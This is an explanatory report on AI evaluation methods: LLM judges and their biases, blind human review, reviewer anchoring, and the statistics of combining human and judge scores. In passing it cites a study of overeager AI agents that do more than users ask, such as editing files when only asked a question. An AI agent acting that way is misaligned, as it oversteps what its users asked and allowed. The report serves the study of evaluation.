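# Combining Blind Human Review with Language-Model Judge Scores in AI Evaluation

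## Human ratings, language-model judges and their errors

AI evaluation measures how well an AI system does its work, such as how often a medical assistant answers correctly or which of two chatbots writes the clearer summary. A simple program can grade questions that have one right answer. Much of what people ask of language models has no single right answer, so evaluators used to pay people to read and rate the outputs. Now they usually use an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to grade another system's output, and people check some of its verdicts. A person's verdict on an output is called the human label, written Y, and the judge's verdict on the same output is written Ŷ.

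Cost is the main reason for replacing human raters with language-model judges. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of labelling by expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the early case for model judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, collected answers from six models, and asked both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare pairs of answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 85% of votes, while two human raters agreed with each other on 81%. The argument is that a model can stand in for a human rater if it disagrees with people no more than they disagree with each other.

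Their own data limit the argument somewhat. With ties counted, the two figures fell to 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with people also ranged from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so it was lowest on close comparisons, where evaluators most need help.

### One output, from prompt to reported average

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy chain's assistant whether two medicines are safe together. The evaluation software sends the question and the assistant's response to the judge, along with grading instructions and perhaps a reference answer, and the judge returns a verdict of "pass". The judge grades all N = 10,000 of that month's outputs this way. A pharmacist also labels n = 200 of them, ideally in blind review, meaning she does not see the judge's score, other reviewers' scores or which system wrote the response. Those 200 outputs, labeled by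 both the judge and the pharmacist, form the calibration set. Someone then reports that the assistant answered 91% of questions correctly.

A reported score, such as 91%, usually comes from the judge. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the common practice. Researchers compare the judge with an expert on a convenience sample, find that agreement clears some threshold, and from then on report only the judge's ratings, leaving the expert's out of the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly finds that most pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it with heuristics, such as polling the judge with several prompts.

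A judge may pass or fail a single output, give it a graded score (such as 1 to 5), or choose between two answers to the same prompt. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of systems. Graded scores require fewer judgments, but they can miss small differences and may drift when the judge model changes. A reference answer can help with all three kinds of verdict. In a small test on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

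Evaluators who use pairs must also decide how to handle ties, which can cause much of the disagreement between raters. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the disagreements between two raters, one had called a tie and the other had picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed fairly well.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

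Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, pass or fail answers to questions about videos. Two annotators who could not see its verdicts labelled 200 of the same answers. (Another language model settled the 30 cases on which the two annotators split, so these human labels are not purely human.) The judge's prompt contained four worked examples, two accepted and two rejected. Their counts give this table:

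| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 71 | 42 | 113 |
| People fail | 40 | 47 | 87 |
| Total | 111 | 89 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes, here 71/113 = 0.63. Specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails, here 47/87 = 0.54. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. This judge's J is 0.17. Judge bias is the average of Ŷ − Y, here (111 − 113)/200, or minus one percentage point.

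Judge and people gave the same verdict on 118 of the 200 answers, or 59%. Raw agreement of this sort flatters everyone when one verdict is common: two raters who each pass 90% of outputs at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from the two pass rates alone. In the table, p_e = (113 × 111 + 87 × 89)/200² = 0.507, so κ = (0.59 − 0.507)/(1 − 0.507) = 0.17. The κ between the two annotators was 0.69.

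Agreement on graded scores is usually measured by correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their rank order. Correlation ignores a constant shift, so a judge that scores every output exactly one point higher than people do has a correlation of 1 and a bias of one point. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) used kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for scores across 20 datasets. GPT-4o, then the best performer, had an average kappa of 0.28 and an average correlation of 0.50, but its results varied widely between tasks.

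### Error that averages out, and error that does not

The judge in the table was wrong on 82 of 200 answers, but its pass rate was only one point below the human one because its 40 false passes and 42 false fails nearly cancel. Random errors are equally likely in either direction, so they affect an average less as the number of outputs grows. The standard error of a 50% pass rate is about 3.5 points over 200 outputs and half a point over 10,000.

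Collecting more verdicts does not reduce bias. Ahmad and colleagues kept the same 200 answers but gave the judge a different set of examples, three accepted and one rejected. The judge then made 66 false passes and 7 false fails, and its pass rate rose to 86%, compared with 56.5% for people. More verdicts would narrow the error bar around that 29.5-point gap but would not close it. Raw agreement rose from 59% to 63.5% despite the bias, which suggests that high agreement is not enough to show a judge is reliable. The new examples also covered a different mix of question types, though that seems unlikely to explain such a large jump in the pass rate.

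Even the happy cancellation in the table is partly luck. If θ is the share of outputs that are truly good, the judge's expected pass rate is

P(Ŷ = 1) = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this relation to show that an imperfect judge tends to overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones. If the judge from the table scored a much better system, with θ = 0.9, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would report 0.63 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.1 = 0.61, about 29 points too low. The judge also multiplies every true difference between systems by J, so with J at 0.17, a real improvement of ten points would show up as less than two. The formulas that correct a judge's average start by solving this relation for θ.

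### The judge's systematic errors

The best-known bias concerns the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases, and most of the judges they tested favored the first answer. This bias has largely faded. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five later models pairs of identical responses and found an order bias of at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first.

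Formatting mattered far more. On the same scale, the five judges' bias toward markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) over plain prose with the same content ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Two human annotators preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. This comparison rests on only 30 pairs.

The evidence on answer length is less clear. Three of Soumik's judges favoured answers padded with filler, one was neutral and one slightly preferred the shorter text. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested more recent judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* and found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. Longer answers may be better, and the physician review that could settle this was still incomplete.

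The same study contains the clearest recent measurement of self-preference, the tendency of a judge to rate its own model's outputs too highly. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising clinicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Because a strong model may be right to rank itself first, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), ranging from 0.32 places for the smallest Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the names reduced the effect by only 0.09 places. Hiding a system's name from the judge therefore does not remove self-preference, presumably because judges respond to a familiar style and not to the label.

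The last source of error is the labels on the examples in the judge's prompt, which produced the 29.5-point error above. The effect ran in only one direction. When the prompt contained three rejected examples and one accepted example, the judge's pass rate was within 1.5 points of the human figure.

Evaluators seldom test language-model judges for bias. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 36 of the 49 studies it reviewed reported no such test.

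### People make errors too

Reviewers get tired, but the evidence on whether this makes them less accurate is mixed and comes mainly from radiology. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes an experiment in which 40 radiologists and residents read 60 bone examinations before and after a day of clinical work. Their accuracy fell by at least 4%. By contrast, *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)* followed 23 readers through 40 breast scans and found longer blinks, a sign of fatigue, but no loss of accuracy. The results may differ only because a session of 40 cases is much shorter than a working day.

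In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns.

Some disagreement comes from limited expertise. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.17 between a non-expert and a professional annotation team who labelled the same 90 astronomy items. Every model tested agreed with the professionals at least slightly better than the non-expert did. The labelling scheme is probably also partly responsible, since no pair of raters, human or machine, agreed reliably when using it.

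### Three jobs for human review

Language-model judges and human reviewers both make mistakes, so evaluators need to decide what the pharmacist's 200 labels are for. Human review can measure a system's average quality, check the judge, or stop a bad output before it does harm. Each purpose calls for a different design, and labels collected for one can mislead evaluators who reuse them for another.

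To measure average quality, reviewers need a random sample of all outputs, including the unremarkable ones that the judge passed. Each output must have a known chance of selection, and the final estimate must use the human labels. Kim argues for this approach, treating the human rating as the quantity to estimate and the judge's score as cheap auxiliary data.

Checking the judge requires enough good and bad outputs. If 5% of the assistant's answers are bad, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten bad ones, and an estimate of the judge's specificity (the share of bad answers it correctly identifies) from ten outputs can easily be off by 25 percentage points. An evaluator would therefore deliberately look for more bad answers. Blind review also matters here, because a reviewer who has seen the judge's verdict may anchor on it, and the check then partly compares the judge with itself.

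Stopping bad outputs requires reviewing answers before release and sending the riskiest ones to people. Suppose the judge flags 500 of the 10,000 answers and the pharmacist rejects 200 of those. Her review is useful, but her 60% acceptance rate doesn't estimate the assistant's overall quality, and nobody has read the other 9,500 answers. *OLAF* (2025), a framework for annotation with language models, lists missing rare but important cases as the main risk when a model screens material before human review.

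### Are human labels the right target?

Nearly all the statistical methods in this field treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human disagreement is either absent or already resolved by an agreed procedure. This assumption is reasonable enough when the question is well defined and the reviewer is competent.

Human ratings are a doubtful standard for a language-model judge when the judge may know more than the reviewer. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, a language model was consistently more accurate than linguists in training and nearly as accurate as a senior researcher. Human ratings are also a doubtful standard when competent people disagree for good reasons. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as part of what an evaluation should describe, and a majority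 vote would erase it. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models can also share a bias. Agreement between them is then weak evidence that their ratings are correct.

The choice of human raters can determine whether a judge appears to agree with people. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used a single judge to score 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated. The judge's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality rated, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated above 0.6 with those of the other four, so carelessness does not explain the gap. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article being summarized but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. The experts had seen one another's scores before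 a second round of rating, so the two panels differed in procedure as well as skill, and Narayanan does not claim to know which difference matters. Still, an evaluator who corrected the judge with the crowdworkers' labels would get a precise estimate of a rating that barely distinguishes between systems.

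## How blind human review works

An evaluator can use the pharmacist's labels to check the judge only if the judge did not influence those labels. What reviewers see while they work can change what they write, even if they are competent. To prevent this, an evaluator can hide the judge's scores and reasons, the system's name, and the result that the study's designers hope for.

### What to hide from reviewers

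The judge's verdict is the most important thing to hide from reviewers, because a reviewer who knows it tends to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The judge's written reasons should also be hidden, since a fluent explanation reveals the verdict and makes it more persuasive.

If reviewers see each other's scores, one may defer to the other, and their agreement then no longer shows that the rubric is clear or the label is reliable. Hiding the system's name prevents reviewers from grading a company's reputation or favouring their own team's model.

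The hypothesis is the hardest thing to hide from reviewers. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests models that turn written instructions into workflow diagrams. Two reviewers labelled 100 outputs without seeing the judge's verdict, its rationale, or the model and method behind each output. Both had co-written the paper, so they knew the hypothesis, but they could not tell which outputs would support it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which studies AI agents that do more than their users ask, takes a similar precaution. In one test, some agents had received an explicit policy beforehand, and reviewers did not know which ones.

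### How strongly a displayed verdict influences people

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, compared people's judgements made before and after seeing a machine's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and received assessments from a fictitious AI system. The statements within each case all supported the same conclusion, but in the third case the system's assessment contradicted them. One group saw the assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement before seeing the assessment. In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first (Cramér's V = 0.29, a medium-sized effect).

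In the second experiment, 260 participants rated guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. There were nine cases, three of them misleading. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who had seen the wrong assessment gave an average guilt score of 28.2, compared with 18.1 for those who had not. When the statements pointed to guilt, the average was 70.8 for those who had seen it and 79.8 for those who had not. Both gaps are about half a standard deviation.

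In the first experiment, only 25 of 150 people endorsed the wrong assessment, and the order of the steps made no detectable difference to that number. But only 58 gave the right answer while the assessment was on screen, so the other 67 must have chosen the middle option, "medium probability of guilt". Anchoring can therefore distort labels even when reviewers often reject the machine's assessment.

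Correct advice may help reviewers. In the first experiment, people who saw the assessment first did better on the two cases where it was right, but this advantage disappeared in the second experiment. Even this help is a problem for an evaluator, because if reviewers improve where the judge is right and get worse where it is wrong, their labels hide the errors they were supposed to reveal.

The effect was very large in a labelling task closer to AI evaluation. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers tagged 200 excerpts from community conversations about Covid-19 with themes such as mistrust of vaccines, some unaided and others with tags suggested by GPT-4. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. The majority applied 40% of GPT-4's tags when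 unaided and 81% to 87% when shown them, depending on how the interface displayed the suggestions.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade the models that had made the suggestions. GPT-4's average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, even though the model's tags were the same in both comparisons. Agreement among annotators, usually taken as a sign of careful labelling, was misleading too. All five annotators applied 8% of the suggested tags when working unaided, but 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. The suggestions didn't save time either. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt and assisted ones took 66 to 79, though the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question. The annotators were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and experts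 with firm criteria might well be less swayed by suggestions.

Some evaluators still validate a judge by showing reviewers its decisions. In *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding in videos, five psychology experts read the judge's labels and justifications for 300 cases and endorsed 90.13% of them. That figure could mean that the judge is good or that the experts rubber-stamped its verdicts, and the design cannot show which. Similarly, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that when clinicians make few edits to AI drafts, it may mean that the model is accurate or that the drafts got too little scrutiny.

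Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried both blind and non-blind review in *LongDS-Bench*, a test of AI agents on long data-analysis sessions. A coding agent had sorted the failures into error types. Reviewers who chose the type themselves matched the agent on 81.5% of 200 cases. Reviewers who saw the agent's choice and evidence agreed with it on 89% of another 200. The second sample deliberately included borderline cases, which should have lowered agreement, so the 7.5-point gap may understate the effect of showing reviewers the agent's choice. However, the gap is only about twice its standard error, and the two samples contained different cases.

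### A blind review, step by step

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants a blind check of its judge. The evaluator first draws outputs at random so that nobody can choose flattering examples. A simple random draw is likely to miss a verdict that is very rare. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether two research ideas are the same, and in one set of pairs the judge found a full match in fewer than one in a thousand. A random sample of 40 of those pairs would have at most a 4% chance of containing a match. The evaluator can instead draw at random within each verdict, taking some outputs the judge passed and some it failed, and later correct for the different sampling rates.

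Someone who will not be reviewing removes anything that could identify the system behind each output, including model names, filenames, metadata and any sentence in which the assistant names itself. Each output gets a random code, and reviewers cannot see which code belongs to which system. The evaluator also shuffles the outputs separately for each reviewer, so that no system always appears when reviewers are fresh. If reviewers compare pairs, the evaluator randomizes which output appears on the left.

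Reviewers need a written rubric, preferably the one the judge received. Xu and colleagues gave people the judge's instructions, so disagreements are less likely to come from different wording. Reviewers can still misread the rubric. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* includes a rule about agents that edit files when the user has only asked a question. The reviewer and the judge agreed on just 7 of 10 cases, partly because the reviewer excused edits that seemed immaterial, although the rubric made no such exception.

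The evidence that reviewers see needs as much thought as the rubric. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, reviewers saw only what the judge saw: the instructions, the criteria and the agent's replies. This fairly tests whether the judge assesses replies as people do. But if an agent wrote that it had updated a customer's record, neither the judge nor the reviewers could tell whether it had, because they did not see the database. The benchmark checks that separately with a program. To learn whether the judge is right, an evaluator may need to give reviewers more evidence than the judge had.

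Reviewers then score alone. Having at least two people label some of the same outputs shows how often competent people agree, and the judge's agreement rate is hard to interpret without that figure. In *IdeaTaste*, three annotators labeled all 40 pairs independently, and the majority answer became the human label. The judge also evaluated the same pairs five times, and its verdicts agreed with each other 77% to 90% of the time, depending on the question, so they could not all match any fixed set of labels.

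Each reviewer's answer should be locked before the judge's verdict is revealed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, shows annotators the model's labels only after they have given their first judgement. The evaluator must also keep that first answer, because most of the benefit of blinding disappears if reviewers can revise their answers and only the final version is kept. In Agudo and colleagues' study, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right on the misleading case. After they saw the wrong assessment and could respond to it, only 43.2% were right, not significantly better than the 34.2% in the group that saw it from the start.

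The evaluator compares the labels only after this, counting false passes and false fails separately. The comparison can easily overstate how well the judge agrees with people. *CRM-Agent-Bench* reports that its judge matched people on 92 of 96 decisions, but reviewers had labelled 108. The two reviewers disagreed on the other 12, so the 96% agreement rate covers only cases on which the reviewers agreed.

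Adjudication, a further review that settles a disagreement, is useful because people make many of the mistakes, but it can also bias the result. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study of hospital quality measures in which human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies between AI and human staff. But an adjudicator who reviews only disagreements can only raise the judge's agreement rate, because nobody looks for cases where the judge and the reviewer made the same mistake. Adding a random sample of cases where they agreed, and hiding which verdict came from the machine, reduces this problem.

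### Reading an agreement rate: two audits

*LongDS-Bench* also contains a good example of a blind audit. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had marked agents' answers as right or wrong against a reference answer. Xu and colleagues selected 450 of these verdicts, balanced across subject areas, models and the judge's decision. Three people reviewed 150 each, without seeing the judge's score or rationale. They matched it on 419 cases, or 93%:

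| | People: right | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 207 | 22 | 229 |
| Judge fails | 9 | 212 | 221 |

(The paper's text gives 225 passes and 225 fails, but the discrepancy is too small to matter here.) Of the 31 errors, 22 were wrong answers that the judge passed, so this judge was somewhat lenient.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, report a slightly higher figure for the judges used to evaluate Brain Researcher, a platform of AI agents for brain-imaging analysis. They checked a random 20% of the scored results by hand and confirmed the recorded verdict for 261 of 272 items (96%). All 11 disagreements were about whether a cited source supported a claim, and the judge had been too strict in nine of them.

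The three-point gap does not show that Brain Researcher's judges are better. Reviewers who check an item against a recorded verdict can anchor on it, and in the comparison of error types above, displaying the label was associated with a larger gap of 7.5 points. The tasks also differ, because matching an answer to a reference is a yes-or-no decision, while support for a claim is rated on a scale. All 11 differences were a single step on that scale. Cohen's kappa was 0.94 for Brain Researcher and 0.86 for *LongDS-Bench*, but kappa corrects for chance agreement, not anchoring.

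The samples also represent different populations. A random sample reflects the mix of verdicts the judge actually gave, whereas a balanced one over-represents the rarer verdict. To recover the agreement rate over all outputs, the evaluator weights each row of the table by its real share. If the judge passes a share w of all outputs, then

agreement = w × 207/229 + (1 − w) × 212/221

The five models in *LongDS-Bench* scored about 41% on average. With w = 0.41 the formula gives 93.7%, barely different from the raw figure, because the judge's real verdicts were already fairly balanced. (A full correction would also weight by model and subject area.)

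Reweighting matters much more when one verdict dominates. Suppose the judge had passed 90% of all outputs, with the same error rates in each row of the table. Among 1,000 outputs, it would pass 900, of which about 86 would be wrong, and fail 100, of which about 96 would be wrong. It would catch 96 of 182 wrong answers, a specificity of 53%, whereas the unweighted table gives 212/234, or 91%. Agreement would fall only to 91%, so the problem would be hard to detect from agreement alone.

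In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, reviewers checked four positive, three negative and three borderline verdicts for each judge. The paper weights precision and recall back to the full set of audits, and warns that ten cases per judge can reveal only a badly miscalibrated judge.

### Blind comparison by experts, and what style gives away

Blind review is possible for long and complicated work, but it takes a lot of expert time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by human professionals. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the main results use nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 in total for each model. The best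 model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. (A win against a tie counts as half agreement.) The grader agreed with experts less often when judging work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits the self-preference described earlier. For an evaluator comparing OpenAI's models with competitors', this matters more than the overall gap, which looks small. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommended human experts as the main method.

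The experts were probably not completely blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers removed model names from filenames but left the style and content alone to avoid altering the work under review. Rewriting every output in one house style would better hide which model wrote it, but it would also remove some of what the experts were grading, because they counted format and layout as part of quality.

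A language-model judge has the same problem. *WorkFactory* (2026), which trains agents for office work, uses an automated version of GDPval with a prompt that tells the judge not to infer a model's identity from style, filenames or metadata. Such an instruction probably has little effect, because the judges tested by Ansari and colleagues strongly favoured their own answers even without names.

An evaluator can measure how well the blinding worked by asking human reviewers, after they submit their final scores, to guess which system wrote each output. With four equally represented systems, a reviewer who can't tell them apart should guess correctly about 25% of the time. A reviewer who guesses correctly 60% of the time was not really blind, and the evaluator can check whether that reviewer's scores favour particular systems.

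### Unaided scoring and shifting criteria

Hiding the judge's verdict also removes help that reviewers might need. Dietz, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, accepts that independent scoring prevents anchoring, but objects that it leaves people unsupported in a difficult task. A reviewer must read a long response, hold a complex rubric in mind and produce one number. Two reviewers may interpret the rubric differently or overlook different facts, and the work is tedious enough that people disengage. (Dietz overstates the case against the alternative, though. The essay cites Agudo and colleagues as finding that people usually agree blindly with a system they see first, when in fact few participants did.)

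The objection also draws on criteria drift, a term from Shankar and colleagues' *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners grade a language model's attempts to extract names of people and organisations from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to accept those with mostly proper nouns. Another participant said of one criterion, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

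Reviewers' standards can drift as they grade, so if the protocol locks their answers, the first label and the hundredth may reflect different standards. One of the practitioners twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Reviewers can reduce the problem by grading a practice batch and settling the rubric before starting the real sample. One participant in the study suggested at least 20 examples. The practice labels should stay out of the calibration set, and if the rubric changes again, reviewers need to relabel the earlier outputs, still blind.

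Dietz proposes that people decide which pieces of information, or "nuggets", a good answer to each request must contain, and that a language model check which nuggets appear in each response. Suppose a customer asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. A pharmacist might list two nuggets: the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and the customer should ask a doctor before taking it. The model then looks for both in every version of the assistant's answer. The pharmacist writes the list without seeing a model's verdict that could influence her, and she does not need to read hundreds of similar answers.

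Some indirect evidence suggests that narrower questions make people more consistent. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, two reviewers marked 28 anonymised responses against separate criteria, 852 decisions in all. They agreed on 89.6% of them, and a single model judgement agreed with a reviewer on 89.9%. Both rates are far above the 70.8% among GDPval's experts, who compared whole pieces of work. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, but the higher agreement is what we would expect from Dietz's argument.

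A list of facts can miss errors, since an answer can contain both of the pharmacist's points and also a dangerous dose that she never thought to rule out. Drift also remains a problem because she may discover what belongs on the list only after reading some answers. The model can also match facts to text incorrectly, so people still need to check a blind sample of its matches. Dietz's essay reports no experiment comparing the method with ordinary blind scoring. It also mentions plans to have software link nuggets to responses before people read them. Reviewers would then see a machine's suggestions first, which could bring anchoring back.

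## Combining a human score and a judge score for one output

After a blind review, every output the pharmacist graded has two scores, hers and the judge's, and the evaluator has to combine them into one.

### Fixed weights

The simplest method is a fixed weighted average, such as 70% human and 30% judge. Averaging makes sense only if the human score can be wrong too, so the target here is not the human label but a true score T, roughly the average that many careful reviewers would give. The two scores are then

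Y = T + e_H and Ŷ = T + b + e_J

where b is the judge's bias and e_H and e_J are random errors that average zero. If the human score gets weight w and the errors are independent, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true score) is

MSE = w²σ_H² + (1 − w)²σ_J² + (1 − w)²b²

The first two terms are variance and the last is squared bias. Averaging with a human score reduces the judge's bias to (1 − w)b, but removes it only if the judge's weight is zero.

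Suppose the human's error has variance 1 and the judge's has variance 0.25. If the judge is unbiased, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, which gives 0.2 for the human and 0.8 for the judge. If the judge also scores every output one point too high, its mean squared error is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the best weights become about 0.56 for the human and 0.44 for the judge.

| Human weight | Judge weight | MSE, unbiased judge | MSE, judge one point too high |
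|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The 70/30 split is twice as bad as ignoring the human score when the judge is unbiased, but it clearly beats the inverse-variance weights when the judge is biased. Weighting the human score heavily therefore gives some protection against unmeasured judge bias.

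It is better to measure the bias and subtract it from the judge's score. Once the evaluator subtracts the one point, the best weights are again 0.2 and 0.8, and the error returns to 0.20. Estimating the bias from 200 doubly scored outputs adds only about 0.004 to the error. But subtracting one average works only if the bias is the same for every output. Suppose the judge overrates markdown answers by two points and plain ones not at all, and half the answers use markdown. Subtracting the average then leaves a bias of one point upward on markdown answers and one point downward on plain ones. The lowest possible error is again 0.56, unless the evaluator corrects the two formats separately.

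The evaluator also needs to know the variances. When two people score the same outputs independently, half the variance of the difference between their scores estimates σ_H². Subtracting σ_H² from the variance of the difference between judge and human scores then gives σ_J². Running the judge twice on the same output can't replace this comparison with human scores, because the judge can make the same mistake both times.

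Weights from one setting may not suit another. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) compared marks from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 with human marks on 608 assignments from three English universities. Agreement was moderate and varied between universities, and no model was best throughout.

### When only some outputs have a human score

People usually review only a small share of outputs, and it is tempting to use the human score where there is one and the judge's score everywhere else. Suppose people would give the outputs an average of 0.60, the judge gives them 0.75, and people review a random 10%. The reported average is

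0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.735

Nearly all of the judge's bias remains. Blending the scores 70/30 on the reviewed outputs gives a slightly worse average of 0.74. Replacing the judge's scores with human scores on half of the outputs would still give an average of 0.675. Replacement can also distort comparisons between systems. Two equally good systems would score 0.735 and 0.675 if people reviewed 10% of one system's outputs and 50% of the other's.

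In the reviewed sample, the judge scores 0.15 too high. The evaluator can subtract this from the judge's average over all outputs to get a corrected average of 0.60. Methods for correcting an average build on this subtraction and add a weight λ that sets how much the judge's scores count. The weights that work best for a single output are poorly suited to an average. Averaging over 10,000 outputs removes almost all of the random error, but if the judge has a weight of 0.8 and a one-point bias, the average is still 0.8 points too high.

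### Learning the correction by regression

Instead of choosing weights by hand, the evaluator can fit a line that predicts the human score from the judge's:

predicted Y = a + cŶ

The intercept a removes a constant bias, and the slope c compresses scores that the judge spreads too widely. The evaluator can add other predictors, such as the answer's length or whether it uses markdown, to correct a bias that varies with them.

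If an output has no human score, the prediction can stand in for one. If it has both, Haberman and Qian (2004), in *The Best Linear Predictor for True Score*, worked out how to combine them for essays with a human score and computer-measured features. The best linear estimate is a weighted average of the human score and the regression's prediction. With a single judge score and independent errors, the human score's weight works out as

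α = r(1 − R²) / (1 − rR²)

Here r is the reliability of the human score, the share of its variance that reflects real differences between outputs, and R² is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. If the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the true scores, R² is 0 and α equals r, so the estimate mixes the human score with the overall average. If the correlation is perfect, α is 0.

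Suppose the biased judge from the table gives an average score of 7, the average human score is 6, and true scores have a variance of 4. Then r = 4/5 = 0.8, R² = 4/4.25 = 0.94 and α = 0.19. The slope is also 0.94, so a judge score of 9 predicts a human score of 6 + 0.94 × 2 = 7.9. If the pharmacist gave that output a 6, the combined estimate is 0.19 × 6 + 0.81 × 7.9 = 7.5.

When the judge is weak, the regression slope is close to zero, so every output gets nearly the same predicted score. This keeps the average error low but doesn't help anyone find the bad outputs.

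### Models of each rater's reliability

For verdicts such as pass and fail, Bayes' rule replaces the weighted average. A pass multiplies the odds that an output is good by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), and a fail multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity)/specificity. If the odds start even and a reviewer with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 fails the output, the chance that it is good falls to 10%. A pass from the weak judge that Ahmad and colleagues tested (sensitivity 0.63, specificity 0.54) then raises the chance only to 13%. A pass from a judge with 0.95 on both measures would instead raise it to 68%, outweighing the reviewer's fail. The calculation assumes that the reviewer and the judge make their mistakes independently.

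The true verdicts are often unknown, so evaluators cannot measure sensitivity and specificity directly. A family of models dating back to Dawid and Skene (1979) estimates the verdicts and the raters' error rates together. The model infers the likely verdict on each output from all the raters, estimates each rater's error rates against those verdicts, and then uses the error rates to refine the verdicts.

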